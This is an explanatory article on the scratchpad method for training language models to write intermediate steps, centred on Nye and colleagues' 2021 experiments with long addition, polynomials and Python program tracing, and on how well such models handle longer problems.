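# Training Language Models to Write Out Intermediate Steps: The Scratchpad Method and Its Limits on Longer Problems

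## Why a single pass through a transformer is not enough for long calculations

In language model research, a scratchpad is text in which a model writes out the intermediate steps of a calculation before giving the final answer. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) introduced the method in *Show Your Work* and used it to raise the accuracy of language models on long addition, polynomials and Python programs. Later experiments showed that models trained this way often fail on problems longer than any in their training data. The way a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, produces text helps explain both why written steps help and why length matters.

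### Tokens, attention and layers

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens, the pieces a language model works on. A token may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a group of digits. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) compared models whose tokenizers split numbers differently. Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B receive 147 as three tokens, one for each digit, while Llama-3 receives it as one.

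Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software then picks a token, appends it and runs the model again on the longer sequence. Each run is called a forward pass. The model generates the answer to a sum in the same way as any other text, so it produces the leftmost digit first. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can read and write at once. It was 1,024 tokens for the model that Nye and colleagues used on Python programs.

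In a forward pass, the network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention mixes information between positions by taking, for each position, a weighted average over the tokens so far, with weights calculated from the vectors. A small feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. A weighted average doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so the model also needs a position encoding, which marks where each token is in the sequence. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, added this encoding to the token vectors before the first layer.

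A transformer layer processes all positions at the same time, which makes training fast. It also means that a longer input adds parallel work but hardly any sequential work. A 40-layer model runs its 40 layers one after another to produce a token, whether the prompt asks for 2 + 2 or for the sum of two forty-digit numbers. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) counts the longest chain of elementary operations, such as an addition or multiplication, that can lie between one token and the next. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the chain has at most 11,322 + 20·log₂T operations, where T is the number of tokens in the sequence. Doubling the length of the text therefore adds 20 operations to an upper bound of more than 11,000.

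Within a single pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. Writing a token gets around this limit because the token becomes input to the next pass, so the first layer can use a result that the last layer produced. A model that writes a hundred intermediate tokens goes through its layers a hundred times.

### The carry in 999 + 1

Students learn to add numbers from right to left. In each column, they add the digits and any carry from the previous column, write down the last digit of the total, and carry the rest.

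| Column | Digits | Carry in | Total | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 9 + 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Tens | 9 + 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 9 + 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Thousands | none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first digit of a sum can depend on every column. For example, 999 + 1 = 1000, but 998 + 1 = 999 and 989 + 1 = 990, so lowering either the last or the middle 9 by one changes the first digit of the answer from 1 to 9. A person adding on paper writes that digit last, after working through the carries, but a language model that answers directly has to produce it first, so it must work out the whole chain of carries in a single forward pass.

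A transformer may still be able to do this sum in one pass, because carries need not be worked out column by column. A column whose digits add up to 10 or more always sends a carry on, one that adds up to 8 or less never does, and one that adds up to 9 sends a carry on only if it receives one. Two neighbouring columns together also behave in one of these three ways, so one can combine columns in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and work out all the carries for a thousand columns in ten rounds. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general result. An automaton is a device with a fixed set of internal states that moves from state to state as it reads symbols, as an adder does when it keeps track of the carry. A transformer can reproduce T steps of any automaton with a number of layers that grows only as the logarithm of T, and for a large class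 of automata the number need not grow at all.

So shallow networks are limited less by what they could represent than by what they learn in training. Liu and colleagues trained shallow transformers on many such tasks and found that they learned shortcuts of this kind, which were accurate on sequences like those in training but poor on unfamiliar lengths. Baeumel and colleagues found a cruder method in three pretrained models with seven to eight billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). When these models add, they seem to predict each carry from the next column to the right alone. In 147 + 255, the middle column adds up to 9, so whether the answer starts with 3 or 4 depends on the carry from the units, which can't be determined from the middle column. While Mistral and Gemma were producing the hundreds digit, a simple classifier reading their internal vectors could recover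 the units digit of the answer less than 24% of the time.

Baeumel and colleagues predicted that a model looking only one column ahead would get the first digit of a two-number sum right 97.4% of the time. They measured 97.1% for Gemma and 94.6% for Mistral when the prompt contained no worked example. However, the prediction treats all nineteen possible sums of two digits as equally likely, when 9 is the most common, occurring in one pair in ten. Weighting for that lowers the prediction to 95%, so the agreement is weaker than it first appears. The pattern of errors is better evidence, because both models did well on sums where one column of lookahead is enough and badly on sums where it is not. Baeumel and colleagues did not test whether larger models look further ahead.

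### Attempts before 2021

Recurrent networks, which predate the transformer, read their input one symbol at a time and pass a vector, the state, from each symbol to the next. The number of successive operations therefore grows with the input, whereas a transformer's depth is fixed. In *Learning to Execute*, Zaremba and Sutskever (2014) trained recurrent networks to read short Python programs character by character and predict the number each program prints. The programs had to be simple enough to evaluate in a single left-to-right reading with constant memory, so they contained no nested loops, and every multiplication had one small factor. With a training schedule that mixed easy and hard examples, the network reached 99% accuracy on adding two nine-digit numbers. But for each digit it predicted, Zaremba and Sutskever supplied the correct preceding digits, even if the network had got those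 wrong. They wrote that accuracy would almost surely be lower if the network had to rely on its own output.

An ordinary recurrent network makes only one update for each symbol, however hard the symbol is to process. Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, introduced a way to vary the number of updates. He added an output, the halting unit, that gives a number between 0 and 1 after each update, and the network keeps updating on the same input until these numbers add up to 0.99. A penalty during training discourages needless steps. Graves tested the method on parity, the task of determining whether a string contains an odd or an even number of ones. He presented up to 64 bits all at once, so an ordinary network had only one update in which to solve the task. It was wrong almost 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With the halting unit and a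 light penalty, the error fell below 5%. However, the method requires a special architecture, and the results were quite sensitive to the penalty, which had to be tuned by hand.

The large transformers that followed had no such mechanism. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown and colleagues at OpenAI tested GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, using few-shot prompting, which puts a few worked examples in the input and leaves the model's weights unchanged. GPT-3 added two-digit numbers without error and got 80.2% of three-digit sums right, but its accuracy fell to about 25% on four-digit sums and 9 to 10% on five-digit sums. Only 17 of 2,000 three-digit test problems turned up in its training data, and its wrong answers often had a missing carry, so it had not simply memorized a table of sums.

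Language models also did poorly at predicting the output of programs. In *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021), Jacob Austin and colleagues gave a 137-billion-parameter model the source code of short Python functions and asked what each would return for a given input. The model was right 16.4% of the time from the code alone. Fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model on examples of one task, raised this to 20.8%. No form of the prompt raised accuracy above 29%. The model did better with two sample inputs and their outputs but no code (27.2%) than with the code but no samples. It apparently guessed a pattern from the samples and made little use of the code.

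Nye and colleagues, some of whom had worked on that study, attributed such failures at least partly to direct prediction, which means asking for the answer with no written steps before it. They kept the network the same and changed the text it had to produce, whereas Graves had changed the network so that it could take more steps.

Five years of larger models have raised the limit but not removed it. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on arithmetic with numbers of up to 15 significant digits, counting only exact answers. At the minimal reasoning setting, where the model wrote about 21 tokens per problem, it got 76.6% of additions and subtractions right, far better than GPT-3, but 14.2% of multiplications. At the maximal setting, it got 98.4% and 97.8% right, using an average of 8,749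 tokens per multiplication. The researchers told the model not to use a calculator but could not verify that it complied, so they treat its scores as upper bounds.

### Scratchpads, prompted reasoning and reinforcement

To teach a model to use a scratchpad in the 2021 sense, a researcher picks an algorithm, has a program generate its correct steps for thousands of problems, and trains the model to reproduce them. Each line has a fixed format and holds whatever the next step requires, such as the carry and the digits still to be added. Anyone can check a line mechanically. GPT-5's long workings are not scratchpads in this sense.

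Chain-of-thought prompting asks an already trained model to reason step by step, through an instruction or a few examples in the prompt. The model chooses its own steps in ordinary language. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* that the method does not tie the text to a well-defined state or ensure that each step validly follows from the last. The distinction between chain-of-thought prompting and the scratchpad method is not sharp, since Nye and colleagues also tried showing scratchpads to a model as few-shot examples.

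In reinforcement learning, the model typically generates its own attempts, and training makes those that end in a correct answer more probable, so no one has to supply the right steps. Training therefore favors text that is useful for solving the problem, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues note is a different incentive from imitating text that people wrote. Models trained this way may go back over a mistake or try another route, whereas a scratchpad contains such detours only if its designer put them there.

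### What "longer" means

A test is in-distribution when its problems come from the same range as the training problems, and out-of-distribution when they come from outside it. For a model trained on sums of up to eight digits, fresh eight-digit sums are in-distribution and nine-digit sums are not. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, measure the gap by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any one set of problems. It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with nothing in common. They prove that the expected error on the test is at most

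training error + 2B × distance + a term that shrinks as the training set grows,

where B is the largest error possible on one problem. For longer problems this bound is no help. Nine-digit sums lie at distance 1 from sums of up to eight digits, and so do ninety-digit sums; at distance 1 the bound exceeds B, so it allows any result whatever. Whether a model can go one digit further is a matter for experiment.

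Length generalization is success on problems longer than any in training, but a problem can be longer in several ways. It can have more input tokens, such as a program padded with lines that don't affect the result. It can take more steps with no more input. For example, changing one digit in a program can make a loop run nine times instead of twice. The written trace can also be longer because of its format alone. If every step of an addition copies out all the digits still to be added, doubling the number of digits roughly quadruples the copying, and the trace may outgrow the context window long before the addition problem itself does.

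Zhao and colleagues tested the first two kinds separately by training small models from scratch to transform strings of letters. Models trained only on four-letter strings failed on strings of three and five letters, tending to add or drop letters to match the training length. Models trained on a single number of steps also failed on other numbers. Because models failed on shorter strings as well as longer ones, the extra work in a longer problem cannot be the whole explanation. These factors are harder to separate in scratchpad addition, because each extra digit lengthens the input, adds a step and extends the trace.

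## Nye et al. on long addition

Nye and colleagues first tried the scratchpad on adding whole numbers, because the method taught in schools already breaks addition into small steps that a program can write out.

### Writing the algorithm as text

For each training problem, a program writes the scratchpad, one line per step, and then the answer. The model learns to produce this text, called the target, when given the problem.

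Training uses the ordinary objective for language models. Let x be the problem, z₁ … zₘ the tokens of the scratchpad and y₁ … yₖ the tokens of the answer. The probability that the model gives to the whole target is a product of next-token probabilities:

P(z, y | x) = ∏ᵢ P(zᵢ | x, z₁ … zᵢ₋₁) × ∏ⱼ P(yⱼ | x, z₁ … zₘ, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁)

Training adjusts the weights to minimize −log P(z, y | x). Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) write the loss this way in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*. The logarithm turns the product of token probabilities into a sum with one term per token, so a digit in the middle of the scratchpad counts as much as a digit of the answer. Direct prediction omits the scratchpad z and minimizes −log P(y | x).

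During training, the model predicts each token from the correct earlier ones. At test time it receives only x and must generate both the scratchpad and the answer, so a wrong digit in one line becomes part of the input for the next. This test is stricter than Zaremba and Sutskever's, which supplied the correct preceding digits.

For 29 + 57, the input is `2 9 + 5 7`, with spaces so that each digit becomes a separate token. The target is four lines of scratchpad between an opening and a closing tag, followed by the answer.

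| Text | Calculation |
|---|---|
| `2 9 + 5 7 , C: 0` | None yet; the carry starts at 0 |
| `2 + 5 , 6 C: 1` | 9 + 7 = 16: write 6, carry 1 |
| `, 8 6 C: 0` | 2 + 5 + 1 = 8: write 8, carry 0 |
| `0 8 6` | Put the last carry in front |
| `8 6` (the answer) | Drop the leading 0 |

The digits still to be added come before the comma. The answer digits found so far come after it, followed by "C:" and the carry. The calculations in the right-hand column are not part of the target.

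A three-digit sum takes one more line. Zhou, Nova and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning*, use 128 + 367 as an example. In the format of Nye and colleagues it becomes:

| Text | Calculation |
|---|---|
| `1 2 8 + 3 6 7 , C: 0` | None yet |
| `1 2 + 3 6 , 5 C: 1` | 8 + 7 = 15: write 5, carry 1 |
| `1 + 3 , 9 5 C: 0` | 2 + 6 + 1 = 9: write 9, carry 0 |
| `, 4 9 5 C: 0` | 1 + 3 + 0 = 4: write 4, carry 0 |
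| `0 4 9 5` | Put the last carry in front |
| `4 9 5` (the answer) | Drop the leading 0 |

To write the 9 in the third line, the model needs three tokens from the line above: the 2 and the 6 that end the two numbers, and the carry. It never writes the total 2 + 6 + 1, so it has to compute it within a forward pass. There are only 200 such sums (ten digits times ten digits times two carries), and the model never has to look more than one column ahead. Even in 9980 + 29 = 10009, where a carry runs from the tens column to the front of the number, the leading 1 is already in the text when the answer begins, so the model only has to copy it.

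The format doesn't state the rule for carrying, and Zhou and colleagues point out that a worked example can fit more than one rule. For instance, 128 + 367 alone would also fit the rule that the units column always carries and the others never do. Codex, an OpenAI model for code, did extremely poorly on new sums when they put three examples in this format into its prompt. It did much better once each line also contained the column's calculation, such as 8 + 7 + 0 = 15. A model fine-tuned on 100,000 examples needs that help less, because its training data includes each of the 200 cases hundreds of times.

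### How the trace grows

The trace, the full written sequence of steps, grows faster than the problem, because every line repeats the digits still to be added and the answer digits found so far. Take two n-digit numbers and count only those digits, leaving out carries, punctuation, the line with the final carry in front, and the answer. After k columns, 2(n − k) digits are still to be added and k digits of the answer are finished. Summing over the lines from k = 0 to k = n gives

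n(n + 1) + n(n + 1)/2 = 1.5n(n + 1).

The formula gives 9 digits for adding two-digit numbers and 18 for adding three-digit numbers, which matches the tables above. It gives 108 for n = 8 and 165 for n = 10, so using 25% more digits in each number makes the trace about 50% longer.

The model copies nearly all the digits it writes in the scratchpad. For an eight-digit sum, it writes 108 digits, calculating 8 and copying the other 100 from earlier in the text. For a ten-digit sum, it calculates 10 and copies 155.

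Language models of the time often made copying mistakes. Zhou and colleagues examined the errors Codex made with a more detailed prompt, which also repeats the remaining digits at every step. Codex never got a column total wrong. In 54% of the sums it got wrong, it had miscopied the remaining digits of the second number. Most errors came in the early steps, where the most digits remain to be copied.

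Qian, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Limitations of Language Models in Arithmetic and Symbolic Induction*, found a likely cause. They fine-tuned T5, a Google model with 220 million parameters, to copy numbers of up to five digits. The model correctly copied five-digit numbers made of one repeated digit, such as 22222, only 78% of the time. A model can usually find its place in a number by matching the last few digits it wrote, but this fails when all the digits are the same.

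The quadratic growth also limits how far anyone can test the format. Nye and colleagues used only problems whose scratchpad fitted within 512 generated tokens. At 18 digits, the digits counted here total 513. At 16 digits, twice the longest training length, they total 408, and the carries, punctuation and answer would take up most or all of the remaining tokens. Later researchers tried other formats, and *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) compares scratchpads with plain sums and with answers written in reverse.

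### The experiment

Nye and colleagues started with decoder-only transformers, which predict each token from the tokens before it. The models had from 2 million to 1 billion parameters and were pretrained on web documents and dialogue. The researchers fine-tuned each one on 100,000 sums of numbers with one to eight digits, for 5,000 steps with 32 examples per step, or 1.6 passes through the data. They fine-tuned the baseline models the same way, but with targets that contained only the answer.

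The in-distribution test had 10,000 sums of up to eight digits. Two out-of-distribution tests had 1,000 sums each, one with nine-digit numbers and one with ten-digit. Memorizing answers could not have helped much with the longer sums, since there are about 8 × 10¹⁵ pairs of eight-digit numbers alone.

On sums of up to eight digits, models above a critical size solved the task with a scratchpad, while the baseline failed at every size up to a billion parameters. On nine- and ten-digit sums, the baseline failed completely, and the scratchpad models' accuracy rose steadily with model size but did not reach 100%. Qian and colleagues judged from these results that even the billion-parameter model "still does not perform well" outside the training range.

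Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, report that a scratchpad helped with eight-digit addition only in models above about 40 million parameters. By comparison, chain-of-thought prompting in the same survey began to help with math word problems only at tens of billions of parameters.

The threshold may look sharper than the underlying change because, as Wei and colleagues warn, giving credit only for exactly correct answers can make gradual progress look sudden. Suppose a model has the same chance of getting each of the 108 digits in an eight-digit trace right, independently of the others. At 97% accuracy per digit, about 4% of traces have no errors. This rises to 34% at 99% accuracy and 90% at 99.9%. A modest improvement in copying could therefore take a model from mostly failing to mostly succeeding. But Wei and colleagues consider this kind of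 explanation incomplete at best, because sudden gains also appear on tasks that don't require long answers.

The baseline may also have failed because 5,000 training steps were too few. In an addition experiment in *Shattered Compositionality* (2026), a model trained without a scratchpad needed about 60,000 iterations to converge, while models trained with two scratchpad formats needed about 10,000 and 1,000. The task and formats differed from those of Nye and colleagues, so the numbers are not directly comparable. But they suggest that a model can learn to predict answers directly, though very slowly, and GPT-5's results on addition with hardly any written working support this.

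### Why writing the steps might help

Nye and colleagues list four possible advantages of a scratchpad. One is that the model can spend more computation on a larger problem. It writes 17digits for a two-digit sum and at least 134 for an eight-digit sum, counting carries and the answer, with a forward pass for each digit. Graves's recurrent networks could take more updates when an input was hard, but in scratchpad addition the format fixes the amount of computation for a given length. The sum 11111111 + 11111111 gets as many lines as an eight-digit sum with a carry in every column.

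The scratchpad also lets the model keep intermediate results in the text and look them up through attention, so it does not have to hold them all in its internal vectors. Akyürek and Akyürek (2022), in *Notes on Teaching GPT-3 Adding Numbers*, tested which parts of the text matter by prompting a version of GPT-3 with three worked sums. Removing either the written digits and carries or the labels that marked the carry lowered accuracy considerably. However, the scratchpad helped only when commas separated the digits. On numbers in their usual form, examples without steps did better, perhaps because GPT-3 had seen many such sums in training and its tokenizer does not split numbers into single digits.

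More recently, Dalton (2026) studied Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*. He tested it at three successive stages of its training on sums of two, four and six digits. The model wrote a chain of thought rather than a scratchpad. After the last stage, which used reinforcement learning, writing out the steps raised accuracy by 6.2 percentage points on problems where the model finished its response both with and without the steps.

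Dalton then gave the text written at one stage to the model at another stage and asked for the answer. All three versions did better with text from the final stage, and they did about equally well when given the same text. So the gain came mainly from improvements in the text the model wrote, and much less from improvements in how it used that text. Simple classifiers could recover the carries from the model's internal vectors, but when Dalton altered the vectors to flip a carry, the answer changed as long addition predicts in at most 12.5% of trials.

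The third advantage is that a scratchpad keeps slight inaccuracies from building up, as they can when a network passes a vector from step to step. The model must write a token at each step, so a vector that is slightly off still produces a 6. But if the model writes 5 instead of 6, the next line starts from the 5, because a scratchpad, like a chain of thought, has no built-in check on its steps, as Cai and colleagues note.

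Finally, people can read a scratchpad, find common mistakes and change the format to prevent them, which Nye and colleagues found useful in their own work. For example, Zhou and colleagues analyzed Codex's errors and found that it copied badly but added well, which they could not have learned from a list of wrong final answers.

### Does the benefit come from training or from writing?

A scratchpad gives the model more computation at test time and more information in training. For adding two eight-digit numbers, the baseline learns from an answer of eight or nine digits, while the scratchpad model also learns from more than a hundred digits of correct intermediate steps. Nye and colleagues suggest in the abstract of a 2022 workshop version that this extra signal teaches the model to generalize from small computations to larger ones. If the signal were the whole explanation, a model trained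 on scratchpads might keep the benefit after it stopped writing them.

Nye and colleagues tested this by taking models fine-tuned on scratchpads and fine-tuning them again to give the answer directly. These models did not do significantly better than models that had never seen a scratchpad. Nye and colleagues concluded that the extra information in training did not seem solely responsible for the improvement. The experiment fits the view that the model has to write the steps to use them, but it covers only an abrupt change from full working to none.

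Deng and colleagues taught a model to multiply without written working by removing the working gradually. They trained GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters) on full written working, then kept training it while deleting a few more tokens from the start of the working in each pass through the data, until none remained. The model then multiplied two nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy while writing only the answer. Trained directly on answers, the same model got 29% of four-digit multiplications right and none of the nine-digit ones. In tests on seven-digit multiplication, deleting 16 tokens per pass worked less well than deleting 8. So a model can sometimes learn to do written steps internally, and the result of Nye and colleagues does not rule this out for addition.

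Deng and colleagues tested on numbers of the same length as in training, so their result doesn't show whether the absorbed procedure works on longer ones. Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) give some reason to doubt that it does in *Learning through Internalization*. They used the same gradual deletion on simple automata, such as counters that add up a string of numbers and keep only the remainder after division by n. As the transformer wrote fewer of the intermediate states, its accuracy tended to fall on inputs unlike those in training. Those inputs had a different mix of symbols and were not longer, but the decline suggests the model had replaced the step-by-step procedure with a shortcut suited to the training data. Written steps may therefore matter most on unfamiliar problems, even if a model can solve familiar ones without them.

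### From eight digits to ten

The models' success on nine- and ten-digit sums is evidence that they learned something more general than the layouts in their training data. In every line of a ten-digit trace before the final carry line, the digits still to be added in one number and the answer digits already found total ten. In training, that total was never more than eight, so the model has to handle lines of a shape it has never seen. The baseline failed on the same sums.

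But long addition works for numbers of any length, and ten digits is only 1.25 times the longest training length. A model can handle numbers that are slightly longer than its training examples without having learned a general procedure. Qian and colleagues trained a T5 model to copy numbers of up to five digits, and it was almost perfect on random seven-digit numbers but did poorly on longer ones. If they had stopped testing two digits past the training range, the model would have seemed to have learned to copy numbers of any length.

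Qian and colleagues also describe a model that learned the steps of addition but not when to stop. They trained T5 on sums of up to five digits, with the steps written out and a marker on each digit to show its position. The model got every sum right up to five digits, but none from six to ten digits. On one six-digit sum, it added five columns and then wrote the result without adding the sixth.

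Whole-answer accuracy at two nearby lengths can't show which kind of model one has. If a model follows the procedure correctly but gets one digit in a thousand wrong, about 85% of its traces for ten-digit problems would be free of errors, as would about 53% of its traces for twenty-digit problems, which contain 630 digits each by the formula above. Another model might score the same at ten digits and fail on everything from twelve digits up. The rise in accuracy with model size is also ambiguous, because larger models may have learned a more general procedure or may copy more reliably.

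Later researchers tested over wider ranges. Anil and colleagues soon used tasks such as parity to challenge the idea that written steps are enough for longer problems. *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025) reports that several groups have since reached two to three times the training length on arithmetic, with high but imperfect accuracy, by changing the format or the position encoding. One format in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) went from 4 digits in training to 26 in testing, though it required stricter formatting of the input.

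## Nye et al. on polynomials and Python programs

Nye and colleagues designed the formats for addition and polynomials by hand, and the addition format works only for addition. For Python programs, they used an interpreter, the software that runs Python code, to produce the steps, so one format covers any program that runs.

### Polynomials

The task is to evaluate a polynomial of degree three or less. The coefficients and inputs are integers from −10 to 10, and the answers lie between −1,000 and 1,000. For −7x² + 7x + 5 at x = 1, the scratchpad has one line per term, and the answer is the sum of the terms.

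| Text | Calculation |
|---|---|
| `-7*x**2: -7` | −7 × 1² |
| `7*x: 7` | 7 × 1 |
| `5: 5` | None needed |
| `total: 5` (the answer) | −7 + 7 + 5 |

In a few-shot test with four worked examples, a model with 137 billion parameters evaluated 8.8% of the polynomials correctly without a scratchpad and 20.1% with one. After fine-tuning on 10,000 polynomials, a model with 8 billion parameters got 31.8% right without a scratchpad and 50.7% with one.

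The scratchpad helped in both settings, but the better model still got about half the problems wrong. One reason may be that each line requires more work than a line of long addition, which never needs more than two digits and a carry. For 2x³ at x = 7, the model has to write 686 without first writing 7³ = 343, and the total may require adding four numbers at once, some of them negative. The test polynomials came from the same ranges as the training ones, so the experiment did not test longer problems.

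### Tracing a program

For a program, the scratchpad is the trace of one run. It alternates between the line of code that has just run and the values of the local variables after it. The prompt contains the source code and a call such as `output = f(6)`, and the model writes the trace. The training objective is the same as for addition. The function below, a simplified version of one in the prompts of Nye and colleagues, doubles its input twice:

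```
def f(x):
    n = 2
    while n > 0:
        x *= 2
        n -= 1
    return x
```

Its trace for the input 6 is below, without the opening line that defines the function.

| Line executed | Local variables afterwards |
|---|---|
| `output = f(6)` | `{"x": 6}` |
| `n = 2` | `{"x": 6, "n": 2}` |
| `while n > 0:` | `{"x": 6, "n": 2}` |
| `x *= 2` | `{"x": 12, "n": 2}` |
| `n -= 1` | `{"x": 12, "n": 1}` |
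| `while n > 0:` | `{"x": 12, "n": 1}` |
| `x *= 2` | `{"x": 24, "n": 1}` |
| `n -= 1` | `{"x": 24, "n": 0}` |
| `while n > 0:` | `{"x": 24, "n": 0}` |
| `return x` | `{"output": 24}` |

At each step, the model has to predict both the new values and the line that runs next. The next line is usually the one below, but after `n -= 1` execution returns to the `while` line, and once `n` reaches 0 it leaves the loop. Each pass through the loop adds three rows, so with `n = 9` the table would have 31 rows instead of 10.

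Nye and colleagues count an answer as correct if the last state gives `output` the right value, even if the trace has earlier mistakes. They separately count the traces that are right in every line and every state.

### Synthetic programs

The first Python test used small generated programs like the one above, with `while` loops, `if` statements and the constants 0, 1 and 2. There were 400 programs for training and 200 for testing, and the inputs were random digits from 0 to 9. The model had 137 billion parameters.

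| | Few-shot | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prediction | 11% | 20% |
| Scratchpad | 26.5% | 41.5% |

The few-shot scratchpad score depends on a change to the scoring rule. With three worked examples in its prompt, the model usually computed the final value but labelled it `v0`, the variable these functions return, instead of `output`. Its accuracy under the original rule was roughly zero, so Nye and colleagues accepted a correct value of `v0` instead. In the example they print, the function adds 2 to its input, 8, and doubles the result. The model correctly computed 20 but labelled it `v0`. It had also left out the line `output = f(8)`, which may be why it used the wrong name.

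The change is reasonable for testing whether the model can carry out the computation. But the researchers made it after seeing the model's output, and direct prediction could not make the same error because it outputs no variable name. The fine-tuned comparison needed no such change, and the scratchpad's advantage there was larger, at 21.5 percentage points compared with 15.5.

### Human-written programs

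MBPP, the set of 1,000 short programming problems from the earlier study by Austin and colleagues, is harder. Each problem comes with a correct Python program and three test inputs. The programs use strings, dictionaries, recursion and imported libraries as well as whole numbers. Nye and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 374 of the problems and counted a test problem as solved only if the model predicted the correct output for all three inputs.

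With so little training data, the scratchpad solved only 5.1% of the tasks, compared with 10.3% for direct prediction. It did slightly better on single inputs, with 24.6% of outputs correct compared with 22.0%. However, only 6.7% of its traces were entirely correct, so most of its correct outputs came from traces that contained a mistake. If these mistakes occur more or less at random, a model will seldom get all three inputs of a task right.

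To get more data, the researchers had the pretrained model write 80 candidate solutions to each training task. They discarded the candidates that crashed and ran the rest on the task's three inputs, which gave them 17,000 new programs with traces. They also tried training the model on two outside sources before the MBPP data. One was CodeNet, a collection of programs people had submitted to coding problems, from which they extracted 670,904 traces. The other had about 9 million examples of a single line of Python with the variable values before and after it runs, such as b = 15 before `b = b // 2` and b = 7 after it.

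| Method | Training data | Tasks solved | Single outputs right | Traces right throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prediction | MBPP | 10.3% | 22.0% | – |
| Direct prediction | MBPP and model-written programs | 5.1% | 12.3% | – |
| Scratchpad | MBPP | 5.1% | 24.6% | 6.7% |
| Scratchpad | MBPP and model-written programs | 17.3% | 35.5% | 26.8% |
| Scratchpad | The same, with single lines | 23.4% | 43.5% | 40.2% |
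| Scratchpad | The same, with CodeNet | 25.2% | 45.3% | 42.1% |
| Scratchpad | The same, with both | 26.6% | 46.0% | 41.9% |

The model-written programs more than tripled the share of tasks that the scratchpad model solved and halved the share for direct prediction. Many of these programs don't solve the task they were written for, but their traces are still accurate because the interpreter records what each program actually does. A ten-line trace also contains ten small examples, and the same kinds of line, such as adding to a counter or testing a condition, recur across programs. Nye and colleagues say in their workshop abstract that the model does better despite having to predict many more tokens, because each prediction is easier.

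In direct prediction, each run provides only one output to learn from. Two attempts at the same task may differ by a single character and return different values for the same input, and the training data doesn't show where they diverge. The new programs may also have made it less useful to guess what a correct function would return from its name and input, without following the code. Such guesses can sometimes work for MBPP's own programs, which are correct, but not for faulty ones. Both explanations fit the drop from 10.3% to 5.1%, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

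The single-line examples contain no loops or jumps, yet adding them raised the share of tasks solved by 6.1 points, so a good part of the difficulty lay in working out what one line does. Adding both outside sources solved 26.6% of tasks, hardly better than the 25.2% with CodeNet alone, a difference of about three tasks.

### The limit of 512 tokens

These results cover only 212 of MBPP's 500 test tasks. As with addition, the model could generate at most 512 tokens, and Nye and colleagues scored a task only if the correct traces for all three of its inputs fit within that limit. They did this to separate the effect of the limit from that of the method, and they left longer traces to future work.

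The selection removes the tasks with the longest traces, which the scratchpad could not have finished. Direct prediction writes only the answer, so trace length doesn't limit it, but it was also scored only on the 212 remaining tasks. If the best scratchpad model had failed on all the excluded tasks, it would have solved about 11% of the full test set. The experiment also can't show length generalization, because the test traces had at most 512 tokens, while the training traces could fill the model's context window of 1,024 tokens.

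### Longer windows and shorter traces

Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025), in *What I cannot execute, I do not understand*, repeated the experiment with a window of 8,192 tokens. They fine-tuned Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B on traces from about 300,000 Python functions. On CruxEval, a benchmark of 800 functions of 3 to 13 lines each, accuracy was 49.3% with direct prediction and 78.7% with the scratchpad.

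They also tried two ways of shortening the text. A compact scratchpad lists only the variables that have changed since the previous step. A dynamic scratchpad keeps no history. The model is given the program and the current state, predicts the next state, and repeats from there. The state therefore has to include any needed information that would otherwise be in the history. In a loop over the letters a, b, a, for example, the current letter alone doesn't distinguish the first a from the last, so the state also records the number of passes.

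On CruxEval, the compact version scored 79.7% and the dynamic one 73.3%. The dynamic version scored higher on three functions that can run for a very long time: a 4-bit binary counter, a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, and one that counts the steps in a Collatz sequence (halve an even number, triple an odd one and add 1, and stop at 1).

| Method | Collatz | Binary counter | Fibonacci |
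|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prediction | 4 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Full scratchpad | 4 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Compact scratchpad | 5 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Dynamic scratchpad | 8 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 5 of 5 |

In the longest successful run, the dynamic scratchpad model made 14,055 correct predictions in a row. A model needs about 99.995% accuracy per step to have an even chance of that, but this one had 96.3% on single steps in CruxEval. Its errors must therefore occur mainly in certain kinds of step. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues found that most of them involved picking characters out of strings or changing the strings, which a binary counter never does. The scores are rough because each function had at most nine inputs, but they suggest that a model can follow a simple loop for thousands of steps if the text it has to read doesn't keep growing.

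### Code World Model

Later in 2025, Meta used traces on a far larger scale. Its FAIR CodeGen team released Code World Model (*CWM*, 2025), which has 32 billion parameters and a context window of 131,000 tokens. The training data included traces of more than 120 million Python functions. The team added these traces midway through training, before teaching the model to follow instructions, whereas Nye and colleagues had fine-tuned a finished model.

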